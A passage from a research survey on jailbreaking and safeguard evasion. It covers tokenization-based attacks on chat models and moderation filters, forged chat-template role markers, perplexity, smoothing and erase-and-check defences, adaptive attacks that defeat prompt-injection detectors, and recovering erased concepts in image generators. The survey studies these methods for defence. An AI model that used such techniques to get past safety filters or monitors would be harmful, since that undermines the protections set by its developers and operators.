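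Models mostly still work on text divided into unusual tokens, even though such sequences are rare in their training data. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three chat models on 20 English benchmarks whose text had been randomly divided into tokens. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama-3.1-8B 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B 73.1%. Even when every character was a separate token, Qwen kept 90.8%. English is a favourable case, though. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) found that, across 27 languages, random division lowered scores by an average of 23.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and 9.9% for the newer Gemma-3-12B. The losses were greater in languages whose words the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces.

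The model's internal states also differ depending on how the text is divided into tokens. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) compared OLMo-2-7B's activations for standard and unusual divisions of the same prompt over the course of training. The difference shrank in most layers but never disappeared, and it grew in the last layer. A model can therefore interpret an unusual sequence correctly and still respond to it differently.

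Geh and colleagues tested whether refusals are among the things that change. Their program starts from one division of a harmful request and moves step by step to similar ones, each time keeping the division that makes an agreeable opening to the answer more likely. They ran it on three open models from 2024 and scored the answers with StrongREJECT, an automated judge that gives 0 for a refusal or useless answer and up to 1 for a fully helpful one. The table shows average scores on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, along with the best of three established attacks that change the text:

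| Model | Standard tokens | Searched tokens | Best text attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.023 | 0.275 | 0.073 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.020 | 0.150 | 0.429 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.015 | 0.214 | 0.447 |

The search made every model more compliant, but it beat the text attacks only on Llama 3. It also worked when combined with them, and one combination reached 0.670 on OLMo 2. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated 23.65% of Llama 3's answers extremely harmful, compared with 1.06% with standard tokens.

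Geh and colleagues suspect that the cause is a difference in the amount of training. Pretraining is extensive enough for a model to learn what many divisions of a text mean, while refusal training uses far less data, nearly all of it divided in the standard way. Zheng and colleagues' results partly support this. They found that models understand oddly divided text even before they are trained to follow instructions, but treat it as misspelled and continue with misspellings of their own. Instruction training then teaches them to answer such text fluently. Fluent answering thus seems to carry over to oddly divided text better than refusal does, although no experiment has compared the two directly.

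The same token sequences also weakened two moderation models. Meta's Llama Guard missed 3.27% of AdvBench requests in standard form and 16.15% after the search. On a set of 45 requests, its misses rose from 15 to 25. Google's ShieldGemma, which offered little protection even against requests in standard form, went from missing 53.27% of AdvBench to missing 63.27%.

In this test, each guard had the same tokenizer as the chat model and received the same unusual token numbers, so a mismatch between them did not cause the failure. A guard that received the request as text would have tokenized it in the standard way and kept its lower miss rate. The attacker must control the token numbers, which text-only services do not allow, and the search requires the model's output probabilities, which many companies withhold. The attack is therefore mainly a concern for downloaded models and hosts that accept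 token arrays.

### Markers that users should not be able to type

The control markers in a chat template are tokens, so a user whose text can produce them can forge a turn in the conversation. *MetaBreak* (Zhu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that forged role markers have defeated safeguards on deployed services, and that stripping reserved tokens did not fully stop the attack.

One defence, StruQ (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), is designed for programs that apply a fixed instruction to untrusted data, such as "Is this email trying to sell me something?" followed by the email. The program passes the instruction and the data separately to a front end, which joins them with markers that have their own reserved token numbers. Before joining them, the front end deletes any copies of the markers from the data. It repeats the deletion until none remain, because removing one copy can create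 another. For example, deleting "ab" from "aabb" leaves "ab". Chen and colleagues also trained the model on examples with a second instruction hidden in the data, where the correct answer followed only the program's instruction.

For this to work, the tokenizer must turn each marker into its reserved number and never produce that number from any other text. A marker with a typo or different capitals then becomes ordinary tokens, which the model has learned not to treat as commands. Such near copies worked at most 1% of the time. All user input must also pass through the front end, since a user who could send token numbers directly could include the reserved ones, and the filter would have no text to delete.

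On Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, two early open models, injections with exact copies of the markers succeeded 96% of the time without the defence and never with it. Injections that a program had optimized against the model still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama, down from 97%, and 56% on Mistral, down from 99%. The quality of ordinary answers hardly changed. The reserved tokens contributed less than one might expect, since a version that used ordinary text as markers, with the same training and a filter for those markers, also held the success rate of injections with forged markers to 1%, with slightly worse answers.

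StruQ does not suit open-ended chat, because users would have to label which parts of their own messages are instructions. It also was not designed to stop users from asking for harmful content. OpenAI later used a related scheme with more levels of authority in GPT-4o mini.

### Repairs and their costs

A service can normalize characters first, replacing look-alike letters with standard ones and removing invisible characters. It has to send the cleaned text to both the filter and the chat model, or they will again receive different inputs. Normalization mostly harms people who write in languages other than English, because accents distinguish words in many languages, and Persian and several Indian scripts need invisible joining characters for correct spelling. It also does nothing against TokenBreak, which adds ordinary letters.

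A host that accepts token numbers can convert them back to text and tokenize it again. Every input then becomes a standard sequence, which reduces the attacker from $X_2$ to $X_1$. Geh and colleagues call this a complete solution only if no two token numbers stand for the same string, and Llama 3 has 309,862 pairs that do. The conversion may therefore swap one token number for another, which is inconvenient for a customer who needs exact numbers. The swap does not bring the attack back, because the result is still what the tokenizer produces from text. Customers also lose nonstandard token sequences that can be useful. Zheng and colleagues raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2% just by grouping the digits from the right.

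Stripping reserved markers from user text is easy but can damage legitimate documents. StruQ's filter also deletes every pair of hash marks, because models treated them as a substitute for StruQ's own marker. Many documents use hash marks for headings, and if someone asks for help with a chat template, stripping the markers would remove the relevant part of the question.

Giving the filter the same tokenizer as the chat model removes one source of disagreement, but the filter may still be worse at interpreting the text, as Llama Guard's misses show. A classifier's weights depend on its vocabulary, so changing the tokenizer usually means training a new classifier. Most chat models use BPE, so matching them would also mean giving up the Unigram tokenizers that withstood TokenBreak.

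The tokenizer can also help detect disguised text. BPE gives common strings their own tokens, so an encoded message breaks into many short pieces. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, propose flagging text with an unusually low ratio of characters to tokens. In their example, GPT-4o's tokenizer turns a 613-character passage from a speech into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a simple letter-substitution cipher, the same passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. On about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each, cut-offs between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token separated plain from encoded text with more than 99% accuracy for all four tokenizers they tried. The check adds almost no computation, since the service has to tokenize the text anyway. For messages that are only partly encoded, they apply the check to a few tokens at a time.

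The method works much less well on Chinese and Arabic, where ordinary text also has few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore use GPT-2's older tokenizer, which splits characters in such scripts into fragments, to identify text in these scripts and treat it separately. They did not test disguised text in those scripts. The filter would not reliably catch the other attacks either. "Finstructions" has 13 characters in three BPE tokens, or 4.3 per token, well above the cut-off. "Penguin" has two tokens under either division, so its ratio does not change.

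Someone who runs a downloaded model can skip all of these checks, but its developer can train it on varied divisions of the same text. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* that random division cut the accuracy of a small Llama model with standard training by 29.8%. Fine-tuning on randomly divided text removed most of the weakness without hurting accuracy on standard text or slowing the model down. Sampling all divisions evenly helped against both random divisions and those chosen by a search, while an existing technique that favours certain divisions helped against random ones but did worse against those chosen by a search. Ghosh and Jyothi found that such training in English alone also made models more robust in other languages. Both groups measured accuracy on harmless questions, so whether the same training would make refusals more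 robust is still untested.

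## Moderation models, statistical filters and certificates defined over text

A moderation model can miss a harmful message even when its tokenizer works well. Most current models read a prompt or an answer as text and predict a single verdict, "safe" or "unsafe". Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safety Reconstructed* how such models come to rely on a few suspicious phrases, are too confident, and can change their verdict when the same phrase moves to another part of the prompt. Researchers have therefore proposed defences to supplement classifiers. Some measure how unusual a text is, and others change it at random to disrupt an attack. A few come with a certificate, a mathematical proof that no attack in a stated set will succeed.

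### Perplexity filters

Automated searches for attack prompts often produce gibberish. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, looks for a string, typically 20 tokens long, that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. The search ignores grammar, so the string rarely looks like language.

A perplexity filter uses a language model to detect such strings. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, defines the perplexity of a text $W$ with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$ as

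$$\mathrm{PPL}(W)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/100, the perplexity would be 100. The filter blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold.

A high perplexity score means the text is hard to predict, whatever its content. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 136.60 and "This film is bad" 237.38. "This film is goodd" scores 1,044.97, so a typo raises the score far more than reversing the meaning does.

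If $T$ is the vocabulary, the filter covers $T^+$, the set of non-empty token sequences. The formula is undefined outside this set because the model gives probabilities only to tokens in its vocabulary, so $p(w_i \mid \dots)$ does not exist for a learned vector that matches no token or for a vector from an image encoder. If the input consists entirely of such vectors, $n$ is zero and the formula divides by zero. A host could replace each vector with the nearest token and score the result, but the score would then be for a different input, and Akar's experiments showed that the nearest tokens can have quite different effects from the original vectors.

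Within text, the filter works well against the attacks it was designed for. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench. The filter therefore always passed plain harmful requests and was meant only to catch added strings. It caught every GCG string aimed at four of five small models and 99% of those aimed at the fifth. A version that scored ten tokens at a time caught them all.

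Jain and colleagues then changed GCG so that it also searched for low perplexity. Nearly all the new strings passed the ordinary filter, but only about 20% passed the ten-token version. When they pushed perplexity lower still, the strings stopped working as attacks. The ordinary filter also flagged about 6% of harmless instructions on average, and the ten-token version flagged about 9%. Jain and colleagues considered this too many for a service to reject outright and suggested sending flagged prompts to other checks.

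*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable strings but poorly against one that produces readable text. Code, web addresses and mathematics can also trigger false alarms because they are naturally hard to predict. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), an attacker who knew about the filter could lower the perplexity of planted text below the average for clean documents without changing the text's meaning.

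### Random changes and a vote

Strings found by GCG are also fragile. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that changing 10% of their characters could reduce the attack's success rate to below 1%. Their defence takes advantage of this in four steps:

1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt and change a random $q$% of the characters in each.
2. Run the chat model on every copy.
3. Judge whether each answer is harmful, and take a majority vote.
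4. Return an answer that agrees with the majority.

If each copy has an independent probability $\alpha$ of producing a harmless answer, the vote comes out harmless with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

With ten copies, this is 99.4% when $\alpha = 0.8$ but 37% when $\alpha = 0.4$. Voting therefore helps only when the random changes already defeat the attack in most copies.

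To calculate $\alpha$, Robey and colleagues assumed that the attack string is $k$-unstable, meaning that it fails whenever $k$ or more of its characters change and works otherwise. For a harmful request $G$, the guarantee covers the set

$$\{G+S : S \text{ is a } k\text{-unstable string}\}.$$

A host can't tell by looking at a prompt whether it belongs to this set. An attack written in ordinary sentences may survive many typos, which puts it outside the set. An image is also outside the set because it has no characters to change.

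In tests with enough copies, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, both early open models, to below 1%. It only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 of PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary language. The defence also requires $N$ times as much computation and can make ordinary answers worse. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. A variant that answers the original prompt after it passes the vote avoided such losses on another benchmark.

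Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption behind the guarantee and found that it rarely holds. As they changed more characters, the attack's success rate fell gradually and did not drop to zero at any particular $k$. For random character swaps on Llama 2, the curve that best fitted their data was

$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013,$$

which never falls below 1.3%. They replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$ once $k$ characters have changed. On their curve, $\varepsilon$ is 5% when $k$ is 6, and ten copies are then typically enough to certify a 95% chance of stopping the attack. This is more realistic, but $\varepsilon$ comes from measurements of known attacks on two small models. The certificate gives no protection against a new attack that survives more changes, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra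 assume an attacker who does not adapt to the defence.

Other defences use different random changes. Cao, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM*, drop tokens at random and reject a prompt if the model refuses too many of the shortened copies. In their tests, attack success fell from nearly 100% to about 10% or less. Their theorem requires

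$$L \ge \frac{M(1-p)}{p},$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens in the request, $M$ the number in the inserted attack and $p$ the share of tokens dropped. This ensures that each copy loses at least $M$ tokens, so the whole attack could disappear. If $p$ is 0.3, a 20-token attack is covered only when the request itself has at least 47 tokens. The model must also refuse the shortened requests often enough. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposes rewording the prompt instead, which does less damage to ordinary requests than random typos. All of these methods still need text to change.

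### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) provides a guarantee that does not depend on how fragile the attack is. Its procedure, erase-and-check, runs a safety filter on the prompt and on many shortened versions of it, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

Suppose a harmful request $P$ has 100 tokens and an attacker adds a suffix of 20. The host receives 120 tokens and does not know where the request ends. It checks the whole input, then the input without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to 20, which makes 21 checks. The last check covers the first 100 tokens, which are exactly $P$. If the filter flags $P$ on its own, the host will block the input, whatever the 20 added tokens were. If the suffix has only 13 tokens, the host reaches $P$ when it erases 13. The guarantee therefore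 covers the set

$$\{P+s : s\in T^*,\ |s|\le 20\},$$

where $T^*$ contains all token sequences, including the empty one, and $|s|$ is the length of the suffix. With Llama 3's vocabulary, there are about $10^{102}$ suffixes of exactly 20 tokens, and 21 checks are enough for all of them.

The proof holds only if one of the shortened inputs is $P$. If the suffix has 21 tokens, every version contains at least one attack token, and the filter might miss every version. A learned vector is not a token, so the proof does not cover an input that contains one. The filter would still catch a harmful request that the attacker leaves in the text. But if the attacker moves the request into an image or a learned vector, erasing tokens from the remaining text can never produce $P$.

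The guarantee also does not cover changes to the request itself. For example, with a BPE tokenizer, erasing tokens from the TokenBreak misspelling "finstructions" does not restore "instructions". A certificate also does not help when the filter has nothing harmful to recognize, a gap that Schwinn and colleagues exploited in a similar guarantee.

Kumar and colleagues extended the proof to tokens inserted elsewhere in the prompt, but the number of checks grows quickly. For a 120-token input with up to 20 added tokens, it is:

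| Where the attacker may add tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| In one block at the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 2,211 |
| Scattered anywhere | More than $10^{22}$ |

Even with a small, fast classifier, guarding against six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt.

Kumar and colleagues reported certified accuracies of 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they had trained for the task. The procedure always blocks an attacked prompt if the filter flags the original request, so they could get these figures without running any attacks, by measuring how many plain harmful requests each filter caught. The 92% comes from all of AdvBench and the 100% from the 120 AdvBench requests held back from training. Requests of a different kind might give a lower figure.

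When Kumar and colleagues attacked the DistilBERT classifier with GCG, 20-token suffixes made it miss every harmful prompt. A faster version of the token-erasing defence, which checked a random 30% of the shortened prompts, caught more than 90% of the attacked prompts but has no guarantee. More checks create more chances for a false alarm. With suffix erasure, the Llama 2 filter still passed 97% of safe prompts and DistilBERT 98%. When blocks could be erased anywhere in the prompt, Llama 2's accuracy dropped faster, while DistilBERT, whose training had included shortened safe prompts, stayed above 98%.

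### Certificates based on edit distance

Edit distance allows for changes as well as additions. It is the smallest number of single-element insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, developed a certificate for it and tested it on malware detection, where the sequence is a program file and its elements are bytes. Around a sequence $x$, it covers the set

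$$\{x'\in\Omega^* : \mathrm{dist}(x,x')\le r\},$$

where $\Omega$ is a finite set of allowed elements, such as the 256 possible bytes, and $r$ is the number of edits.

The method deletes each element with probability $p$, classifies many of the shortened copies and takes a vote. It's easiest to see why this works for substitutions. If an attacker changes $r$ bytes, all of them disappear from a copy with probability $p^r$, and what remains is the same as for the original file. The attack can therefore lower the share of correct votes, $\mu$, by at most $1-p^r$. If the file needs a share of at least $\nu$ to keep its label, the label is safe for every whole number of edits up to

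$$r=\frac{\log(1+\nu-\mu)}{\log p}.$$

Huang and colleagues proved that the same formula works when the attacker can also insert and delete bytes. In practice they estimate $\mu$ from a sample of copies, so the certificate holds with high probability rather than certainty. Their method achieved a certified accuracy of 91% against up to 128 edited bytes, using about a thousand runs of the classifier per file, whereas checking every possible edit would take more than $10^{308}$ runs.

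This would be hard to repeat with short prompts. With a simple majority vote ($\nu = 0.5$), the formula requires a deletion rate of about 99.5% to certify 128 edits. At that rate, a large program file may still have enough bytes left for a classifier to recognize it, but a 100-token prompt would usually lose every token. A 90% deletion rate would leave about ten tokens and certify at most six edits.

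The certificate does not cover learned vectors because their values do not come from a finite set. Conversely, Huang and colleagues point out that certificates for images, which typically cover small numerical changes, make little sense for program files, because adding $-0.09$ to a byte does not give another byte.

### Attackers who study the defence

An adaptive attacker learns how a defence works and designs an attack against it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences against adaptive attacks. The team used gradient descent, automated search and reinforcement learning, in which a language model learns from the success or failure of its own attack prompts. They also held a competition with more than 500 people. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against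 most of the defences, although most of the papers proposing those defences had reported success rates near zero.

Four of the 12 were prompt injection detectors. Automated search evaded Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor more than 90% of the time, and a fourth detector, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Hackett and colleagues had evaded some of these detectors with unusual characters, but many of Nasr and colleagues' successful prompts were ordinary sentences, such as a note about a company's filing policy. A detector could block these only by also blocking many harmless texts. Using several detectors together did not stop the attacks either. StruQ, which had stopped some optimized injections in its designers' tests, failed in every case.

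The automated search had access to each detector's confidence score, which a service could withhold. People in the competition had only limited information but still found successful attacks in every setting. On one subset of defences, they collectively broke all the scenarios, while the search broke 69%. This comparison favours the people, since a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded.

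Nasr and colleagues did not test a perplexity filter, SmoothLLM or erase-and-check, and a correct proof holds for every input it covers. Their readable prompts suggest how an attacker could find inputs that such proofs don't cover. Fluent sentences have low perplexity, and they are likely to still work with a few typos, as many PAIR prompts did. Erase-and-check has no guarantee for a request the attacker has completely reworded. Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive version of GCG against SmoothLLM and found it no stronger than the ordinary one. But Nasr and colleagues regard current gradient-based searches over text as unreliable, so the failure of one such search is weak evidence that no attack exists.

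### Arguments that filters are limited in principle

Some researchers argue that better classifiers cannot solve these problems. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts with Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A filter that has to decide whether code is malware faces this kind of problem.

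The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not strictly apply to real ones. It also rules out only filters that classify every program correctly. A filter can avoid missing malware by blocking all code it cannot verify, but it will then block much harmless code too.

Glukhov and colleagues' next argument applies to texts of limited length. Suppose a user asks a model to write its answer in a code that only the user can decode. An output filter that doesn't know the code can't rule out that a harmless-looking answer encodes a harmful one. If the filter must block every encoding of a harmful answer, it has to block either everything or nothing. The argument assumes that the model can apply any code accurately and that the filter sees only the answer. They acknowledge that the strict result fails if the filter can also read the prompt,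 which may contain the instructions for the code.

A user can also assemble a harmful answer from harmless parts. Ransomware, for example, contains functions that have legitimate uses, and a user could request them in separate conversations. A filter that checks each conversation separately would not detect the harmful combination. In the most extreme version, the model can give only two answers, which the user treats as 0 and 1 to extract a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 requests, which a host could notice or limit. Requesting larger parts is more practical, but the user must know how to divide the task and put the parts together. Such a user needs less help, though the model may still save them a lot of work.

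Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that have less computing power than the model they guard. This is the usual arrangement, since a filter as large as the model would be expensive and would itself need to be safe. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. One such puzzle asks for

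$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

where $n$ is the product of two secret primes. Without the primes, the only known method is to square $r$ repeatedly, $t$ times in a row. Someone who knows them can first reduce the exponent. With $n = 7 \times 11 = 77$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, the exponent is 1,024. Because $2^{60}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 77, only the remainder of 1,024 divided by 60 matters, which is 4. The answer is $2^4 = 16$, with no need for ten squarings. Real puzzles use enormous primes and values of $t$.

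In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. An innocent prompt can be worded in many ways, and the attacker chooses a wording that encodes the encrypted request. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and follow it, but a filter that runs for much less time cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one.

The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which is unproved, and that the filter has no access to the model's internals. Ball and colleagues built the model in their proof to recover hidden requests, and they describe its behaviour as contrived. The proof shows that some models cannot be protected by a fast prompt filter, but it does not show that any current chat model is one of them.

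Ball and colleagues also prove a limit for output filters, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The limit applies only when the harm itself is hard to recognize, as with a complicated business plan whose consequences are hard to foresee. They accept that filtering is simple when harm is easy to recognize, so the limit may not apply to filters for readable weapon instructions. The section on protections enforced outside the model covers how well such output classifiers work.

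Many supporters of filters reply that a filter can be useful if it makes attacks take more work. Glukhov and colleagues agree that classifiers can make a system harder to attack, and Nasr and colleagues say that detectors stop some unskilled or opportunistic attackers. Robey and colleagues estimate that GCG needs about 256,000 queries to produce one string, while SmoothLLM typically uses 20 or fewer to defend against it. But an attacker may need to generate the string only once, since one string can work on several requests and models. Nasr and colleagues also argue that a defence is not secure if an attacker can break it with a day of computing on a cluster.

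The argument that attacks require too much computation also depends on the input route. Jain and colleagues attribute much of the computation to the difficulty of searching through whole tokens. They estimate that GCG takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as typical attacks on image classifiers, where gradient descent can adjust each pixel directly.

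## Text encoders and erased concepts in image generators

In an image generator, a text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which guide a separate network that draws the picture without receiving the text. Developers have tried to remove unwanted subjects by changing how the drawing network responds to the vectors for certain words, but other vectors can often bring the same subjects back. Most of the research uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open-weight generator from 2022, and there is much less evidence about newer models.

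### How a prompt steers a picture

A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. In training, a program adds random noise to a picture, and a denoising network learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed form of the picture, called a latent, which another network later expands into pixels. Training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\|^2,$$

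where $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $z_t$ the noisy latent at step $t$, $c$ the caption's vectors, and $\epsilon_\theta$ the prediction of a network with weights $\theta$. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each step, often over 50 steps.

The vectors in $c$ come from the text encoder, which in Stable Diffusion 1.4 is part of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. A tokenizer and embedding table first turn the prompt into one embedding per token, as in a language model. The encoder then computes new vectors that take the whole prompt into account. Cross-attention layers in the denoising network compare each region of the picture with these vectors, so the word "truck" can affect the region where a truck is forming.

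The prompt's effect would be weak without a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step the program makes one prediction with an empty prompt, $e_0$, and one with the real prompt, $e_c$, then exaggerates the difference:

$$e_0+\alpha\,(e_c-e_0).$$

Suppose one number in the prediction is 0.20 with an empty prompt and 0.24 with the prompt "truck". If $\alpha$ is 7.5, the program uses 0.50.

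### Training a model to ignore a name

Concept erasure changes a trained model so that it stops generating a chosen style, object, person or kind of image. Most earlier methods map the unwanted concept to a neutral one or to an empty prompt, according to *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025).

A typical method is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota and colleagues published in 2023. It keeps the original weights $\theta$ for reference and trains a copy with weights $\theta^*$. If $c$ now stands for the vectors of the concept's name, and $e_0$ and $e_c$ are the original model's predictions without and with that name, the loss is

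$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-\big(e_0-\eta\,(e_c-e_0)\big)\big\|^2.$$

With $\eta=0$, the copy would learn to respond to the name exactly as the original responds to an empty prompt. A positive $\eta$ pushes the copy's response further from the concept. In the truck example, $\eta=1$ gives a target of 0.16, compared with the original model's prediction of 0.24.

This loss depends on the concept only through $c$, so it trains the model's response to the name but not to other vectors that might also produce a truck. The interface assumption is therefore part of the training.

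Other methods also start from the concept's name. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) rewrites the cross-attention weights in a single calculation. Negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion leave the weights unchanged and instead alter the guidance formula to steer away from the concept during generation. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that weak steering leaves the concept in place, while strong steering also suppresses harmless features.

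### A new word for an erased concept

Textual inversion began as a way to personalize image generators. A user supplies a few pictures of, say, their own dog, and a program adds a new word to the vocabulary. It then searches for the embedding $v$ that makes the model best at denoising those pictures:

$$v_*=\arg\min_v\;\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_v,t)\|^2,$$

where $c_v$ is the text encoder's output for a caption containing the new word. The model's weights stay fixed. In the terms used earlier, the result is a soft prompt one vector long.

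Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, used this technique to test seven erasure methods, all that they knew of for Stable Diffusion in September 2023. Their attacker had the erased model's weights, knew which method had produced it and could find a few example pictures on the web, but could not change the weights. For each erased concept they searched for a new embedding, then compared pictures made with the concept's name and with the new word. These are averages over the seven methods:

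| Erased concept | Measure | Ordinary prompt | New word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten objects | Pictures a classifier recognized | 9.9% | 57.9% |
| Two film stars | Pictures a face detector recognized | 8.2% | About two-thirds |
| Artistic styles | Similarity to the real style, rated by people from 1 to 5 | 1.31 | 3.7 |
| Nudity | Exposed body parts detected in 4,703 pictures | 26 | 171 |

Before any erasure, the model scored 77.9% on the objects and 90.9% on the film stars. On nudity it scored about 100, well below the 171 under attack, but that comparison is uneven because the test prompts often only hinted at nudity, while the attack put the new word in front of every prompt.

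Pham and colleagues write that all seven methods "can be fully circumvented", which is too strong for some of their results. When Forget-Me-Not was used to erase churches, the classifier never recognized a church, whether the prompt used the name or the new word. For parachutes, though, the new word raised recognition from 2.0% to 93.4%. Negative prompts were weak even before any attack, since the plain name still produced a recognizable object 28.6% of the time. But ordinary textual inversion failed against them, so Pham and colleagues had to adapt the search to the changed guidance formula. The strongest version of Safe Latent Diffusion was the hardest to get past, though it sometimes changed the whole content of a picture.

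### Whether erasure is only an input filter

Pham and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly filter inputs, and that the model can still draw the concept but no longer responds to its name. One objection is that the new embedding may add information the model lacks, such as what a truck looks like. Textual inversion learns the embedding from pictures of the concept, and Kuratov and colleagues' experiments showed how much information a single vector can hold.

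Pham and colleagues tried textual inversion on concepts that were probably missing from Stable Diffusion's training data, and on a digit they had left out when training a small model of handwritten digits. It worked much worse in both cases, so the embedding seems to depend on knowledge the model already has. Embeddings found on an erased model also worked on the original, which suggests that both models draw on the same knowledge. A digit model is far simpler than Stable Diffusion, but I know of no better explanation for the combined results.

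In a later paper, *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) measured how far the filtering reaches. They searched for embeddings at set distances from the embedding of "Van Gogh" and tested them on an ESD model with that style erased. The model suppressed the style for embeddings close to the name's but still produced it for embeddings further away. The training changed the network's response in one region of the input space and left most of the rest as it was, so "filter" is a loose word for something that doesn't block the prompt.

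A service that accepts only text limits users to the embeddings that text can produce. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested UCE on ten objects and three styles. A classifier recognized the erased concept in 4.4% of pictures made with its name, 26.8% of those made with optimized text prompts and 71.2% of those made with learned embeddings, which a text-only service would not accept.

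### Text, learned embeddings and starting noise

Unlike language models, image generators take starting noise as an input. Picture-editing programs run the denoising steps backwards from a finished picture to find the starting noise that would reproduce it, called an inverted latent, then generate from that noise with a different prompt. The access levels described earlier do not include this way of supplying input.

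Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, compared all three kinds of input. They erased ten everyday categories, such as airplanes and cats, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, UCE and Receler, the last of which also trains against adversarial prompts. For each test, they generated 150 pictures per category and used an object detector to measure the share that contained the erased concept, called the concept reproduction rate. Without erasure, the rate for ordinary prompts was 96.1%.

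| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial text prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Latent inverted on the original model, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Latent inverted on the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

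Receler's training against adversarial text worked well for text but carried over only partly to embeddings. An attacker who had only the original public model, and tried embeddings from it on the erased model, did much worse than one with access to the erased weights. Adding slight noise to the example pictures raised the success rate of these embeddings to 74.0% with ESD and 54.2% with UCE, but only to 15.1% with Receler.

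The rates above 90% for inverted latents are weaker evidence that a model retains the concept, even though they look like the worst failure. The attacker already has a picture of an airplane, and the model mostly reproduces it. A model that never learned the concept might do the same, but the benchmark doesn't include one. The result matters more for editing services, where a user could upload a forbidden picture and ask for variations. With the concept's name as the prompt, rates on the erased models fell to 57.5% for ESD and 59.7% for Receler but stayed at 91.2% for UCE.

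Weng and colleagues also propose a defence, IRECE. At one denoising step during generation, it uses cross-attention to find the region that corresponds to the erased concept and replaces that region with fresh noise. In the hardest test, the last row of the table, this cut the share of pictures that contained the concept to 35.1% for ESD, 54.4% for UCE and 42.2% for Receler. The rest of the picture stayed largely the same. The defence protects only a service that controls the denoising program.

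### Erased or dormant

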